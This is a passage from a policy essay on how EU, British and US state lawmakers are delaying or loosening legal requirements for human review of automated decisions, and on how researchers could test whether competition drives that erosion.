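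A less noticed change concerns requests for personal data, which people also use to obtain explanations of automated decisions. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council of the EU's June draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples of abuse include a deliberate intention to "adversely affect and burden public authorities". If a claimants' association asked 5,000 people to request their data from the benefits agency and pool the answers, the agency might call this an attempt to burden it. The association could reply that it wanted to understand the system, and the agency would have to prove otherwise. Even so, the dispute could delay the answers by months, hindering one of the few ways people can use their individual rights to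 build shared knowledge.

The Council had expected to agree its position at the end of June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an industry group's account, reports that the Council took the item off its agenda after eight countries, led by Germany, asked for more time. More than 30 industry associations had signed a joint appeal, and AAVIT welcomed the postponement. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry letter from the same week, urged the Council not to put speed ahead of European competitiveness. Industry groups were asking for slower negotiations because they hoped for a law more favourable to them.

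The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had wanted, among other things, an assessment of the law's likely effects. The governments may have changed the Article 22 wording after June. Rudl's report and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focus on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and mention no change to the rules on automated decisions.

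Parliament is further behind. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft by the civil liberties and industry committees. The draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft. But *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and it can't negotiate with the Council until then. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of the year. For now, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

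### Britain's new rule and Colorado's delay

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, has already replaced the general prohibition in the British version of Article 22 with a general permission subject to safeguards. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data no longer has to fit a significant automated decision into one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, so a British benefits agency could automate a housing claim more easily than a disability claim.

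The British Act is firmer than the GDPR on one point, because its text defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. But it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. A government that wanted to save money could lower that standard without a new act, although Parliament would have to approve the regulation.

The reform replaces a prohibition with a right to ask for human involvement. Individual applicants keep most of their protection, at least on paper, but the bank has much less legal reason to employ people who can assess a loan.

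Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI Act before anyone had to comply with it. As passed in 2024, the Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. It also let people appeal unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite the law in their next regular session.

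### Competition or ordinary adjustment

These changes all delayed a safeguard or made automation easier, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. One stated aim of the Data Omnibus is to improve the EU's competitiveness. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and just over seven months to postpone its central duties, though a short amendment is quicker to negotiate than a whole law. Late standards explain only part of the delay. Employers need no technical standard to choose competent overseers and give them enough time, but that duty was also postponed until December 2027. Defenders of the delay could answer that overseers can do little with a system whose maker has not yet built in the means to control it.

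There is also good evidence that legislators were making ordinary adjustments. The standards were late, and enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet might have discredited the law. Parliament and the Council rejected several of the Commission's cuts, and the Council brought back the right in Article 22. Not every government loosened its rules. Italy reserved judicial decisions for people in September 2025, South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York extended its protection of public jobs to local government.

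New York's legislators dropped meaningful human review but kept the job protections, which probably cost more. Public employees have unions to defend their protections, while the people human review would have helped are scattered and mostly don't know it would have helped them. State agencies also have no competitors that could take their customers. This suggests that whether a limit holds depends on who defends it and who pays for it, as well as on how much it costs.

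So far, the changes to Article 14 look more like adjustment than retreat. But this is weak evidence that the article will hold, because legislators can easily keep an oversight requirement that no company has yet had to pay for. The changes to Article 22 are more worrying, because that rule has applied since 2018 and both the British reform and the EU proposal loosen the part that makes organisations employ reviewers.

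December 2027, when the oversight duties are due to start, will be a better test. If legislators postpone the duties again even though the standards are ready in good time, they will need a different reason, most obviously competition. The official explanation for the first delay will look much stronger if the duties start on schedule.

The content of future cuts would also be informative. Legislators are simplifying the law if they mostly make cuts like merging two reporting forms, which saves money without removing any reviewers. But if they keep the forms and shorten or abolish human review, they are giving up the part that protects people's influence. The final version of the Data Omnibus will be an early example, especially if the point about contracts moves from the recital back into Article 22.

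Even an unchanged law can lose its effect, so researchers would also have to look inside organisations. They could measure how many hours staff at banks and public agencies spend reviewing every 1,000 decisions, and compare the trend with the AI systems' error rates. If competition is the main cause of a decline, the hours should fall fastest in companies whose rivals have already cut theirs. If they fall just as fast in agencies without rivals, tight budgets or growing trust in the systems would be a better explanation.

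Britain and Ireland are a useful comparison because their banks work in similar legal traditions but now face different rules on automated decisions. If Irish banks keep their reviewers for several years without losing business to lenders under the British rule, the disadvantage of a stricter law is smaller than its opponents say. If they lose customers and then press for the same exemption, Kulveit and colleagues' argument will be much better supported. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires organisations to publish their review hours, so somebody would have to collect the figures, preferably starting before December 2027.
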